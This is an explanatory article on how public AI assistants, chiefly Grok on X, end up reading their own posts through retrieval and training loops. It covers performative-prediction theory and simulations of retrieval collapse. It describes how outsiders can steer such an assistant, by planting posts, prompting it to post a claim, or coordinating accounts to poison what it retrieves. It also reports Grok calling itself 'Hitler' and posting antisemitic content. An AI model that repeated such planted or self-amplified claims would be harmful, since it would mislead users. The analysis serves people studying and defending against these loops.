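# Feedback loops in AI assistants that read the platform they post to

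## How an assistant comes to read its own words

In July 2025 Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social platform X, gave its surname as "Hitler". Its maker, xAI, acknowledged that this happened because Grok's web search had turned up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler", in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025).

Grok is a public assistant, an AI chatbot that posts its answers where other users can read them and later searches can find them. Most chatbots answer in private. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges on X, points out that even social platforms have mostly kept their assistants in one-to-one chats, as Meta did on Instagram. On X, anyone can call Grok into a conversation, and its answer appears there as an ordinary post. Grok also searches X for material, so its later answers can draw on its own earlier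 posts and on other people's retellings of them.

### From a tag to a published reply

The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that takes text as input and continues it. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a given text, and the weights then stay fixed until the developer trains it again. News from after training can reach an answer only through the input. In a process called retrieval, software fetches posts or web pages and adds their text to the input before the model writes anything.

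Suppose a post on X reports that a bridge has collapsed, and a reader replies, "@grok is this true?" The tag summons the assistant, a feature X introduced on 7 March 2025. Of the tags that Bobek and colleagues sampled over the following weeks, 79.8% were inside an existing thread. The question can't be understood by itself, so the system also has to gather the posts around it. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 41,735 exchanges, each containing two to four posts. A full chain included the post that opened the conversation, the post under discussion, the post tagging Grok and Grok's reply. In shorter threads, some of these were the same post.

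Next, the model may search. X says on its help page that Grok can "decide whether or not to search X public posts" and the live web. xAI's *X Search*, the documentation for developers who build Grok into their own software (last updated 10 October 2026), describes four functions the model can choose from. It can run a keyword search, with results sorted by "Top" or "Latest", run a semantic search, which matches meaning even where the exact words differ, look up users, or fetch a post with its parent posts and replies. The model writes its own queries and may go through several rounds. In one sample record, two searches return 44 posts, including duplicates. A companion tool, described in xAI's *Web Search*, opens pages on the wider web. For the bridge, the model might search X for its name, sort by Latest, and then look for a local newspaper.

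Search results are added to the model's input along with the thread and the system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI writes. The model processes all of this as one long text. Labels can mark which lines came from a newspaper, an anonymous account or @grok, but the model will weigh these sources differently only if its training or instructions lead it to.

X then quickly publishes the answer under the @grok handle and adds it to its search index. When Mei and colleagues collected Grok's replies every hour through X's search interface for developers, the posts were so new that their view and like counts were still close to zero. Older replies stay searchable unless they are deleted, since X lets every developer search the past seven days of posts and lets paying developers search the whole archive back to 2006. Mei and colleagues looked up the same replies 48 hours later and recovered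 85% of them. In most of the deletions they checked by hand, the user's own post was gone too.

### The routes by which output returns

An assistant can most directly come to read its own words in the thread where it is replying. If a second reader tags Grok further down the conversation a minute after it answered the question about the bridge, the first answer is now one of the posts the system may gather. That answer doesn't have to spread or rank well first. A private chatbot also rereads its earlier answers within a conversation, but the same person asked all the questions. In a public thread, the earlier answer may have been a reply to a stranger's slanted question, and the second reader may never have seen that exchange.

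This route is also hard to block with the tools xAI offers. A developer can tell the search tool to ignore up to 20 named accounts, which could include @grok, but this filter applies only to keyword and semantic searches. The developer would still receive @grok's replies whenever the model fetched a thread that contained them.

Grok can find its replies from other threads through platform search, and the hourly collection by Mei and colleagues suggests that a reply becomes searchable within an hour. When someone elsewhere on X asks about the bridge and the model searches for the bridge's name, the matching posts include Grok's earlier answer. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025 and found that it answers about 62% of such calls, which implies over four million new Grok posts a week. Willison noticed in July 2025 that asking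 for Grok's opinion could also make it search for opinions that it or its owner had already expressed, which he thought was probably unintended. xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt requiring that answers not stem from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

Grok cited X more often than any other source in *ShareChat*, a 2025 collection of chatbot conversations that users had chosen to share by link. Of the 14,415 Grok conversations in the collection, 57% included sources, with 40,624 references to X compared with 12,507 to Wikipedia. These conversations took place in Grok's own chat window, so the proportions may differ for replies to tags on X.

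Other people also repost an assistant's output where it can read it. They share screenshots of a strange answer, turn it into a meme, or write a news story about it, usually within hours or days. This is how the surname error arose. Retellings are harder to filter than Grok's own posts because they appear under other names. A news story also gives the words the outlet's credibility, even when the journalist quoted them as an example of a mistake. Text search used to be unable to read screenshots, but xAI now offers developers a setting, off by default, that lets the model view images in the posts it finds.

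An assistant can also encounter its own words through websites and automated accounts that repeat or rework them. Bobek and colleagues had to remove replies by another bot on X, AskPerplexity, which belongs to the AI search company Perplexity. When two such bots answer in the same thread, each can read the other's output. A more direct case is Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok. xAI's web search documentation includes one example that limits Grok's search to grokipedia.com and another that excludes it. This route can take from minutes to weeks, depending on when a site publishes and when a search engine indexes the page.

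Training is the slowest route, because an answer posted today has to wait for the next round, which generally means months. X states that it may share public posts with xAI, together with users' "interactions, inputs and results with Grok", to train and fine-tune Grok and other models. Grok's replies on X are both public posts and results, so both parts of this wording cover them. The policy has changed over time. In July 2024, the technology news site Thurrott reported that the help page still carried a statement that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data", although X had already begun to use posts for training and fine-tuning. The Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC) closed a preliminary inquiry into the practice in March 2025, noting that users can object to it (*Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter*, 2025).

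### The retrieval loop and the training loop

Every route except training belongs to the retrieval loop, in which an assistant's public output, or text derived from it, returns to the same assistant as input without changing the model's weights. In the training loop, the developer trains the model or a successor on data that includes this output, which changes the weights.

An error is easier to repair in retrieval than in training. A wrong claim about the bridge that persists through retrieval affects only answers whose threads or searches contain it, and it stops when the posts disappear or the search skips them. Once a model has absorbed the claim in training, it can repeat it without searching, and deleting the original post does not correct it. But a single reply is a tiny fraction of a training set and may have no effect, whereas in retrieval it may be one of a few dozen posts the model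 reads. Research on the training loop started earlier, under the name "model collapse". *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations of retrieval alone, in which even one self-authored reference (text the model itself had written) could be enough to make the answers degenerate.

The loops also reinforce each other. If retrieval leads an assistant to repeat a claim across X, a later training set will contain more copies of it, and a model that has learned the claim will post it more often.

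It is hard to tell from outside which loop is at work, or whether there is one. Two Grok replies about the bridge may agree because the second drew on the first, because both drew on the same newspaper, or because the same weights tend to produce the same answer to the same question. To show a retrieval loop, a researcher needs evidence that the earlier output was in the later input, or an experiment that removes the earlier output and compares the answers.

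### Why this is a security problem

Most organisations control who may write to the databases they rely on, but a public assistant that searches its platform relies on text that any account holder can add to. The Columbia Journalism Review singled out this direct use of users' posts as what separates Grok from other chatbots that search the web. An outsider can influence the material by posting a claim or by asking Grok a leading question that gets it to post the claim. Grok's post then appears in the search index under its own handle, where it may look like independent confirmation of what the outsider wrote first.

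Three risks follow, and each requires different evidence. Self-reinforcement can happen without anyone meaning harm. Grok misreads an early report about the bridge, a few users quote its answer, and a later search finds four posts that agree, all based on that one mistake. Counting sources would make the claim look well supported.

In deliberate manipulation, someone who wants the assistant to give a particular answer supplies the text for it. The manipulation is coordinated when several accounts or sites organise to do this. Excluding the assistant's own posts from what it reads could slow self-reinforcement, but it would do little against a hundred planted posts by other accounts, and a manipulator can change tactics once a defence is in place.

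Ranking can make either of these worse. Ranking software decides which posts or results users, or the assistant, see first. The model reads only a small part of what matches its query, so the order largely determines what evidence it gets. Sorting by Latest favours the most recent posts. If Top rewards attention, as its name suggests, it would favour a false answer that people shared as a joke over a dull correct one. Most of Grok's replies get few views, so on that assumption a Top search would seldom return an ordinary reply but might easily return a notorious one. Ranking also affects what people see and then repeat, and X describes its recommendations as "powered by Grok".

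Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the search company Naver, make a similar distinction in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They describe a decline in two stages. AI-generated pages first reduce the variety of sources in search results, and then low-quality or hostile text gets into the material that models retrieve. They ran separate experiments with polished, search-optimised text and with text designed to do harm. BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words, let through about 19% of the harmful content, and rankers built on language models let through less. Polished AI text is a separate problem because it can fill the results without containing anything that a filter for harm would catch.

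### What X and xAI have disclosed

It is publicly known that Grok can search X and the web, that public posts may go into its training, and that engagement plays some part. A clause of xAI's privacy policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, lists follower counts, views, likes, reposts and replies among the data the service uses, without stating the purpose. xAI also publishes system prompts for its chat assistant and for "the @grok bot on X", but that record has had gaps. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a passage in Grok's system prompt. Willison found the passage missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI was then updating by hand.

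The bot that answers tags is less well documented than the product for developers. X's help page explains how to open Grok through an icon but does not describe tagging. xAI documents in detail the search tools it sells to developers, but the bot on X may use different tools or different defaults. xAI mentions no default that keeps @grok's posts out of Grok's searches, which is the most important gap for understanding the retrieval loop; it leaves exclusions to the developer. It is also unclear how X computes the Top order and whether xAI removes Grok's own replies from its training data. Researchers can collect the public exchanges in bulk. *@GrokSet* (2026) covers 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025, but threads include only the questions and replies, not everything the model read before replying.

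Grok may not remain the main case for long. In May 2026 Meta began testing a similar assistant on Threads, its rival to X. Users in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore could tag @meta.ai and get a public reply, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*. Meta's sample question was why people were talking about the World Cup that month, which is hard to answer well without reading recent posts or news. EMARKETER's *Threads adds Meta AI replies* gives the example of a request for links to brands that the user had seen on Threads. Both examples imply that the assistant searches some current material, but neither article establishes how far it searches Threads itself or whether its own replies can come up. Meta was still testing public replies in late July, when it extended private chats with the assistant worldwide, as Sizov (2026) reported in a Ukrainian article,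 *Threads Users Can Now Chat with Meta AI in Their Private Messages*. Users can mute the account or hide its replies under their own posts, but Meta would have to say whether the assistant can still retrieve a hidden reply.

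## What the theory of self-influencing predictions says

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that reliable public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would act on any forecast that carried authority, and their actions would change the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces today's mathematical work on the problem back to his objection. The influence of a published prediction or answer on the thing it describes is now called performativity. It can make a prediction false or help it come true. When a traffic app reports a clear road, drivers go there and fill it. A video site that expects a visitor to like a film and puts it at the top of the page makes the click more likely.

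### When a public forecast can still come true

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper the same year, partly answered Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which affect nothing, from public ones. They found that a public forecast can allow for its own effect and still be right if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

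The argument is short when the forecast is a single number. Suppose a pollster publishes p, a candidate's expected share of the vote, and the candidate then receives the share R(p). The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. The difference R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because nobody receives less than 0% of the vote, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because nobody receives more than 100%. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. For example, suppose some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that R(p) = 0.66 − 0.2p. The candidate gets 54% if the pollster publishes 60%, but a forecast of 55% is correct.

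The proof guarantees that such a number exists but gives the pollster no way of finding it. It also fails without continuity. If a block of supporters stays at home whenever the forecast is above 50%, the candidate might get 45% after any forecast above 50% and 55% after any other, so no forecast is right. Using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases of self-defeating predictions at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

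A forecast can change the vote it predicts, so a forecast that matches the result it helps produce is true. Grok's answer about the bridge in the earlier example can change what people post but can't make the bridge fall, so the answer may agree perfectly with the posts it prompted while both are wrong.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists took up the problem in 2020. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) start from a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts (in a language model, the weights). Their main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), which matches each possible model to the data people would generate if that model were in use. Textbook machine learning assumes that the data are the same whichever model the developer deploys.

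The sensitivity, ε, measures how far a situation departs from that assumption. If the parameters of two models are a certain distance apart, the data they give rise to are at most ε times that distance apart, so when ε is zero, the model has no influence on the data. The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's" distance, which is the least work it would take to reshape one set into the other if each were a heap of earth.

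A developer whose data keep shifting will usually retrain the deployed model by collecting new data, fitting a new model to them, and deploying that one. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss, or average penalty for mistakes, when each candidate is judged on the data it would produce.

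Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can move when the developer moves the deployed model by one unit. The curvature γ is the least sharply the loss can bend upwards around the best-fitting model, and the larger it is, the less the best fit moves when the data change. The smoothness β is the fastest the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Moving the deployed model by one unit therefore changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the best fit by at most εβ/γ units. When that ratio is below one, every round of retraining shrinks the gap to the stable model. With γ = 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.3, the gap shrinks to at most 60% of its previous size each round, and to less than 1% of its original size after ten rounds.

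The conditions are strict, and Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail to converge if any of them is missing. If the loss has no curvature, for instance, the model may jump between two extremes forever, however small ε is. Their experiment used real credit records, but they simulated how loan applicants would react to the lender's model. It therefore tests the mathematics but does not show whether real people respond so smoothly.

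Their simplest example is a biased coin. The coin has a visible mark X, either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability 0.5 + μX + εθX. The model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θX, so θ is the predicted bias. The coin's own bias is μ, and ε is how strongly the prediction pushes the coin in the predicted direction. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a coin marked +1 behaves as follows.

| Choice of θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
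|---|---|---|---|
| Static answer, ignoring the influence: μ = 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable answer: μ/(1 − ε) = 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal answer: μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

A developer who starts from the static answer and keeps retraining announces a bias of 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and ends up at 0.143, where prediction and frequency agree. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by 7.5 percentage points but makes smaller errors on average than the retrained model, because the overstated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

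### Echo chambers, steering and power

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a developer collects after deploying one never contradict it. A better model may exist, but those data would not reveal it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why this is hard to escape. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but checking that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would have produced, and the developer has never deployed most of them.

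How much worse a stable model is than the optimal one depends on the strength of the influence. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under their smoothness conditions, the two models are close together when ε is small compared with γ. Without such conditions, the stable model can have the highest possible loss after deployment, as in the constructed cases that Farina and Perdomo (2026) point to in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*.

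The coin also illustrates a distinction that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw between learning and steering. A developer can lower a model's errors by fitting the model to the world as it is (learning) or by pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict (steering). A recommendation system that narrowed its users' tastes would predict them better, but someone who saw only its accuracy figures could not tell whether the improvement came from learning or steering.

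*Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's performative power as how much the people using its service change in response to what the firm does. Formally, it is the most that any action open to the firm could move the average participant's behaviour from what it would otherwise have been. Researchers can estimate this by changing a ranking for some users and comparing their behaviour with that of others. In the paper's economic model, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase a firm's power, and outside options reduce it, to zero when two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services.

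For a public assistant, the relevant action might be a change in which posts it retrieves, and the response would be what users write afterward. Perplexity's bot also answers on X, but it is not a close substitute for Grok, which X builds into its own interface. Like the platform, users have power when they coordinate, because they can shift what a model learns or reads.

### When small changes have large effects

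Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". Their main objection is that thresholds make outcomes jump. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a fixed level, a minute change in the prediction decides whether a patient near that level gets treatment, and the patient's likely outcome changes abruptly. The same kind of discontinuity left the pollster without a correct forecast. Even where the response is continuous but strong, finding a stable model is in general "PPAD-hard", meaning at least as difficult as a family of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

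Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the developer choose at random among several models. In the election with the 50% line, a pollster could publish 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% the other half. The candidate would average 50% over many such elections, and no single fixed forecast would have had noticeably smaller errors. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms*, they proved that a large class of ordinary learning procedures produces such stable mixtures however people respond. The procedure must have "no regret", meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best single model in hindsight.

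The guarantee compares models on the data that arose but doesn't establish whether those data were any good. It also requires many deployments. The newer algorithm in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* needs far fewer, but the number still grows with the number of parameters, and the proof assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley. Language models have billions of parameters and their loss isn't convex, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

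### A signal that survives strong influence

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) takes a different approach to strong influence by assuming that part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, for example, the stable signal might be the part of viewing time that comes from the video's quality, while the rest comes from where the site places the video.

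Write f∗ for the stable signal and f for the deployed prediction. The average outcome is then αf∗ + βf, where α is the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. (This β has nothing to do with the smoothness β above.) When the developer refits the model, a penalty δ discourages large predictions, a standard technique known as regularisation. Each round of retraining gives

f(t+1) = (αf∗ + βf(t)) / (1 + δ).

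This update leaves only the prediction αf∗/(1 + δ − β) unchanged. Each round multiplies the distance from that prediction by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges exactly when |β| < 1 + δ.

Suppose the signal is weak, with α = 0.2, f∗ = 1 and a first prediction of zero. If β = 0.7 and there is no penalty, the predictions run 0.2, 0.34, 0.438 and eventually settle at 0.667. Feedback has more than tripled the signal's own contribution, but the final value doesn't depend on the first prediction. If β = 1.1, the predictions run 0.2, 0.42, 0.662, 0.928 and keep growing. Any penalty above 0.1 stops this growth. With δ = 0.5, the gap between the prediction and its final value shrinks by about 27% a round, and the prediction settles at 0.5. The actual outcome at that point is 0.75, so the penalty makes the predictions stable but too low.

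The predictions are therefore unreliable in size but correct in proportion. If one video is twice as good as another, its final prediction is twice as high, so the videos are still ranked correctly. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, where repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality. His result requires a stable quality signal greater than zero, so it doesn't apply if popularity comes from placement alone.

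The correct order also depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. When feedback is unequal, Hardt's formula applies to each item separately, and the order can come out wrong. For example, a dull but accurate post might have a stable signal of 2 and feedback of 0.5, while a lurid false one has a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.9. With α = 0.2 and no penalty, the accurate post settles at 0.8 and the false one at 2. A penalty of 0.5 restores the right order, with the accurate post at 0.4 and the false one at 0.33. Convergence alone is therefore weak reassurance on a social platform, where people repeat some claims far more readily than others.

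### Training on generated text

The training loop is a case of retraining a model on data it has influenced. When developers train each generation of a model mainly on the output of the one before, the models can lose information about the original data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this "model collapse" in 2023, and researchers have disagreed since then about how easily it happens. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *LLM Web Dynamics*. Some studies found that keeping the old data and adding generated text to it prevents collapse. Others found that even a very small share of generated text can cause it.

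Hardt treats the original human text as the stable signal. Let λ be the share of the next training set that the current model wrote, with the rest coming from a fixed source of good text. If training reproduces the statistics of its data exactly, each round multiplies the model's deviation from that source by λ. When the model writes 90% of each training set, the deviation falls to 35% of its original size after ten rounds and below 10% after 22. The deviation still approaches zero if the share of text from the good source shrinks over time, as long as the sum of those shares across rounds grows without limit.

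Developers rarely throw old data away, though, and keeping all of it makes convergence much slower. When each round adds the same amounts of fresh and generated text to a growing pool, the deviation eventually shrinks like t^(−s), where t is the number of rounds and s is the fresh share of what the developer adds. If s is 10%, halving the deviation takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed, compared with seven rounds without the accumulated pool. The slowdown matters a great deal if the original pool contained an error, but it may not matter if that pool was good, because then there is little to correct.

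Two assumptions limit how well Hardt's calculation applies to collapse on a real platform. First, it ignores sampling error, so a model trained only on its own output stays the same. In practice, collapse arises partly because each generation is trained on only a finite sample of the previous one's text. Second, the calculation assumes that fresh text is independent of the model. A post that someone wrote after reading Grok's answer is human text but not independent, so treating all human-written posts as independent would overstate the stable signal on X.

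### Drift and selection in public text

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) centres on sampling error. Riis replaces language models with n-gram models, which are simple enough to solve exactly. They choose each word by counting which words followed the last few words in their data. In the basic process, a model fitted to a body of text rewrites part of it, a new model is fitted to the result, and the cycle repeats.

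Rare forms disappear by chance even when nobody prefers one wording to another. If a word makes up a fraction p of the text, the chance that it is missing from a new batch of M words is (1 − p)^M. A word that occurs once in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of 10,000. If that batch replaces the whole text, the word is gone for good. Riis calls this drift, after the process by which rare gene variants vanish from small populations. On average, a rare word's frequency does not fall from one batch to the next, but a run of bad luck can still eliminate it.

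Selection covers everything that decides which text people publish and see, including editing, ranking and fact-checking. Riis proves that its effect depends on what it rewards. Suppose models can look several words ahead but publish whatever they generate. Any text that this process leaves unchanged is "shallow", meaning that a model with a short memory could have produced it and looking ahead no longer helps. If publication instead rewards quality, correctness or novelty, deeper structure can survive, provided the rule is gradual enough that text that narrowly falls short still has some chance of being selected.

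Riis also ran the process for ten generations on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Without a filter, rare three-word sequences vanished and the prose became more generic. With a filter that favoured continuable sentences, the model could go on for longer without running out of examples, but it repeated itself more. Riis points out that filters may also remove the failed attempts and intermediate steps that a later learner needs to understand how someone reached a result.

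Riis doesn't claim that modern language models behave like n-gram models, so his results are a guide to mechanisms but not to rates. They still give a reason to examine what a ranking selects for. Riis found that selection for quality or correctness could preserve structure, and ranking by recency or attention applies neither standard.

### From retraining to retrieval

All of these results concern models that change, whereas in a retrieval loop the weights stay fixed and the pool of posts changes. The pool might still reach a state in which new answers leave its balance of opinion unchanged, which would resemble performative stability. But the proofs depend on features of training that retrieval doesn't share.

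One such feature is averaging. A model in training fits all of its data at once, so a small change in the data usually makes a small change in the model. An assistant that reads 20 posts and then says whether a bridge has collapsed may give the opposite answer because of a single post. Such an assistant might always repeat the majority view among the posts it retrieves, with each answer adding another post to that side. If no outside reports arrive, the loop then settles on a collapse when 11 of the first 20 posts say the bridge fell, and on a standing bridge when only nine do. Both end states are stable, and a slight early imbalance determines which one the loop reaches. Hardt's formula has only one resting point, regardless of where it starts. Retrieval also has no equivalent of his penalty δ unless a developer adds one, for example by giving self-authored text less weight.

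Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic version of performative prediction has no memory, since people respond to each model as if it were the first. An assistant whose old posts remain searchable is closer to the setting of Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, where the response also depends on the current state of the population. They found conditions under which retraining still converges. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add an outside component that changes by itself, so the stable point keeps moving. This happens with breaking news, where the number of casualties reported at the bridge may rise while yesterday's answers still turn up in searches. Farina and Perdomo extended their mixture result to data that depend in any way on the entire history of earlier models. Their proof still requires the learner to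 update after each round, which an assistant with fixed weights doesn't do.

*LLM Web Dynamics* studies a setup closer to retrieval, in which n models share a store of text and each add one answer per round. If the store starts with A human posts, generated text makes up nt/(A + nt) of it after t rounds. With five assistants and 100 human posts, that share would reach half after 20 rounds and 90% after 180. Wang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified statistical version, the models become more and more alike until the differences vanish. But the models in that version adjust their parameters as they read, so the proof is about a kind of learning rather than retrieval. It also assumes that no new human text arrives and that models draw from the store at random.

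Real searches are selective, so the share of generated text in the pool can be a poor guide to what a model reads. When Yu and colleagues made 67% of a pool synthetic, search-optimised text, such text made up more than 80% of the results, although the accuracy of the answers held steady. The number of results also matters, and Riis's formula for missing words applies here. If one relevant post in ten is correct, a random selection of 20 has a 12% chance of including no correct posts, and a selection of five has a 59% chance. Unlike a word lost in training, a correct post that a search misses remains in the archive, and a later search may find it. A single item can also have more influence than its share of the results suggests. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse*, one self-authored reference was enough to degrade answers.

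### Loop gain

Loop gain is a simpler quantity and more useful for the retrieval loop. It is the average number of further copies of a claim that each copy causes per turn of the loop. It equals the number of further answers that repeat the claim because of each copy, multiplied by the number of new copies that appear because of each of those answers.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose each answer leads to three copies, counting the reply itself, quotations and screenshots, and each copy leads to 0.2 further answers. The gain is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the claim starts with 100 copies, the next turns add 60, then 36, then about 22, and the total approaches 250. For any gain below 1, the total approaches the starting number times 1/(1 − gain), which here is 2.5 times the start. If each copy leads to 0.4 further answers instead, the gain is 1.2. The first turn then adds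 120 copies, the second 144, and the tenth about 620. Growth continues until something, such as a correction or a loss of interest, brings the gain below 1.

Epidemiologists use the same threshold of one for the number of people each patient infects. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) applies epidemic mathematics to the training loop, treating data collections and models as two populations that infect each other. The sum also matches Hardt's result for feedback of 0.7, where a contribution of 0.2 became a prediction of 0.667, an increase by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3.

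A loop with a gain below one can still do considerable damage. At a gain of 0.9 the loop multiplies the original copies by ten, and at 0.95 by twenty, so a small error in measuring a gain near one changes the forecast a lot. The average gain can also mislead on X because copies there differ so much. An ordinary reply that few people see may have a gain close to zero, while a notorious one grows for days. The loop's speed depends on the route, since one turn takes minutes within a thread and perhaps days through the news.

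It isn't always clear what counts as a copy. An article that quotes Grok's claim about the bridge in order to correct it contains the same words as a post that repeats the claim as true. A keyword search can return either, but the article adds to the gain only if the assistant treats the quotation as support for the claim. A researcher estimating the gain also has to separate the copies that an answer caused from those that would have appeared anyway.

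## What simulations of self-retrieval show

In a simulation, researchers know which texts came from the model because they added those texts. The largest simulation of a retrieval loop so far is *RAG Collapse*, which Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith published in August 2026. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from fetched text.) Druck and Smith had language models use real web pages to answer 1,019 questions, turned the answers into articles, and gave the models those articles as sources for the next round. In 1,216 of 1,528 runs, or 79.6%, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

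### One question, followed through

One of the questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Twitch is a site where people broadcast live video, mostly of games. Druck and Smith gave the OpenAI model GPT-5.2 six web pages on the subject, including Wikipedia's list of the most-followed channels, and asked the question ten times. Language models generate text partly at random, so the ten answers differed. Kai Cenat appeared in all ten, xQc in five, and Squeezie in two.

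They then told the model to expand one of its answers into an online article without changing the answer, and replaced one of the six pages with this article. They asked the question ten more times, replaced another page, and kept repeating these steps. By the fifth round, each streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. Ninja, whom the first answers had often named, no longer appeared, while xQc appeared every time. The answers stayed like this for the rest of the run.

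Much of the outcome was due to chance. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, different streamers remained in the answers each time. In a run about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* disappeared even though all ten of the first answers had included it. Across the experiments, a name in every first answer had a 7–10% chance of dropping out, and names in only a few usually dropped out. This resembles the drift Riis found in simple word-counting models, although here the model's weights never changed.

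### The designs and the definition of collapse

The Twitch run followed a design called Replace One. The model starts with five to ten original pages, and each round an article it wrote replaces one of them, so no originals are left after about ten of the 20 rounds. In Replace All, the model's own articles replace every page after the first round. It is the design closest to the experiments on model collapse in training, and the least like a real search. The Search design removes nothing and adds each new article to a pool with the original pages. In each of up to 30 rounds, retrieval software picks the ten most relevant passages from the pool. As with a real assistant, an article can affect an answer only if the software retrieves a passage from it.

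Druck and Smith defined collapse differently for two types of question. Entity questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as streamers, restaurants or products. Such a question counted as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same entities, regardless of order or wording. Editorial questions, such as "How can I improve my personal branding?", have no list of entities to compare, so GPT-5.2 judged whether pairs of answers were paraphrases of each other. It checked ten of the 45 possible pairs in each round, and the question counted as collapsed if all ten were paraphrases. This slightly overstates how often the answers were unanimous, because if nine answers agree and one differs, ten random pairs will miss the different one about 8% of the time.

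The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed before Druck and Smith added any self-authored text, and the share at the end.

| Design and model | Entity questions | Editorial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% (of 101) | 29.8% → 91.2% (of 57) |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% (of 101) | 21.1% → 94.7% (of 57) |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% → 80.0% (of 60) | 6.7% → 68.9% (of 45) |
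| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% → 91.7% (of 60) | 11.1% → 97.8% (of 45) |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0% → 77.2% (of 101) | 31.6% → 75.4% (of 57) |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7.0% → 73.9% (of 742) | 7.8% → 83.3% (of 102) |

The overall figure of 79.6% pools all of these designs, some of which are much more realistic than others. Of the 1,002 Search runs, 75% ended in collapse, compared with 88% of the runs in which Druck and Smith replaced pages by hand. About 8% of all runs already met the definition of collapse at the start.

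The large Search experiment on 742 entity questions is the best single test, because it combines the most realistic design with the most questions. In it, collapse rose from 7.0% to 73.9%. To save money, Druck and Smith stopped a run in this experiment once every pair they checked had matched for four rounds in a row, so those runs had no chance to recover later. This probably made little difference, since the smaller Search experiment on entity questions had no such rule and ended at 77.2%. When Druck and Smith added no self-authored text, the answers varied only as much as expected from random word choice.

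All three model families collapsed, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro collapsed less often than the others, but the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. It also started from different pages than GPT-5.2 Chat did, because Druck and Smith took the original sources for Gemini and Claude from Google's AI Overviews and those for the OpenAI models from ChatGPT. Questions whose first answers were long and named many different entities were less prone to collapse. The link is modest, with the number of entities accounting for about 12% of the variation in which entity questions eventually collapsed.

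### What one self-authored source can do

Three of the 101 entity questions in the Replace One experiment had collapsed at the start. After Druck and Smith replaced a single page with a self-authored article, 23 of them (22.8%) had collapsed. When every page was replaced at once, 28.7% had collapsed, so one article had most of the immediate effect of a full set. Among editorial questions, 50.9% had collapsed after one replacement and 64.9% after a full replacement, but more than a fifth had already collapsed at the start.

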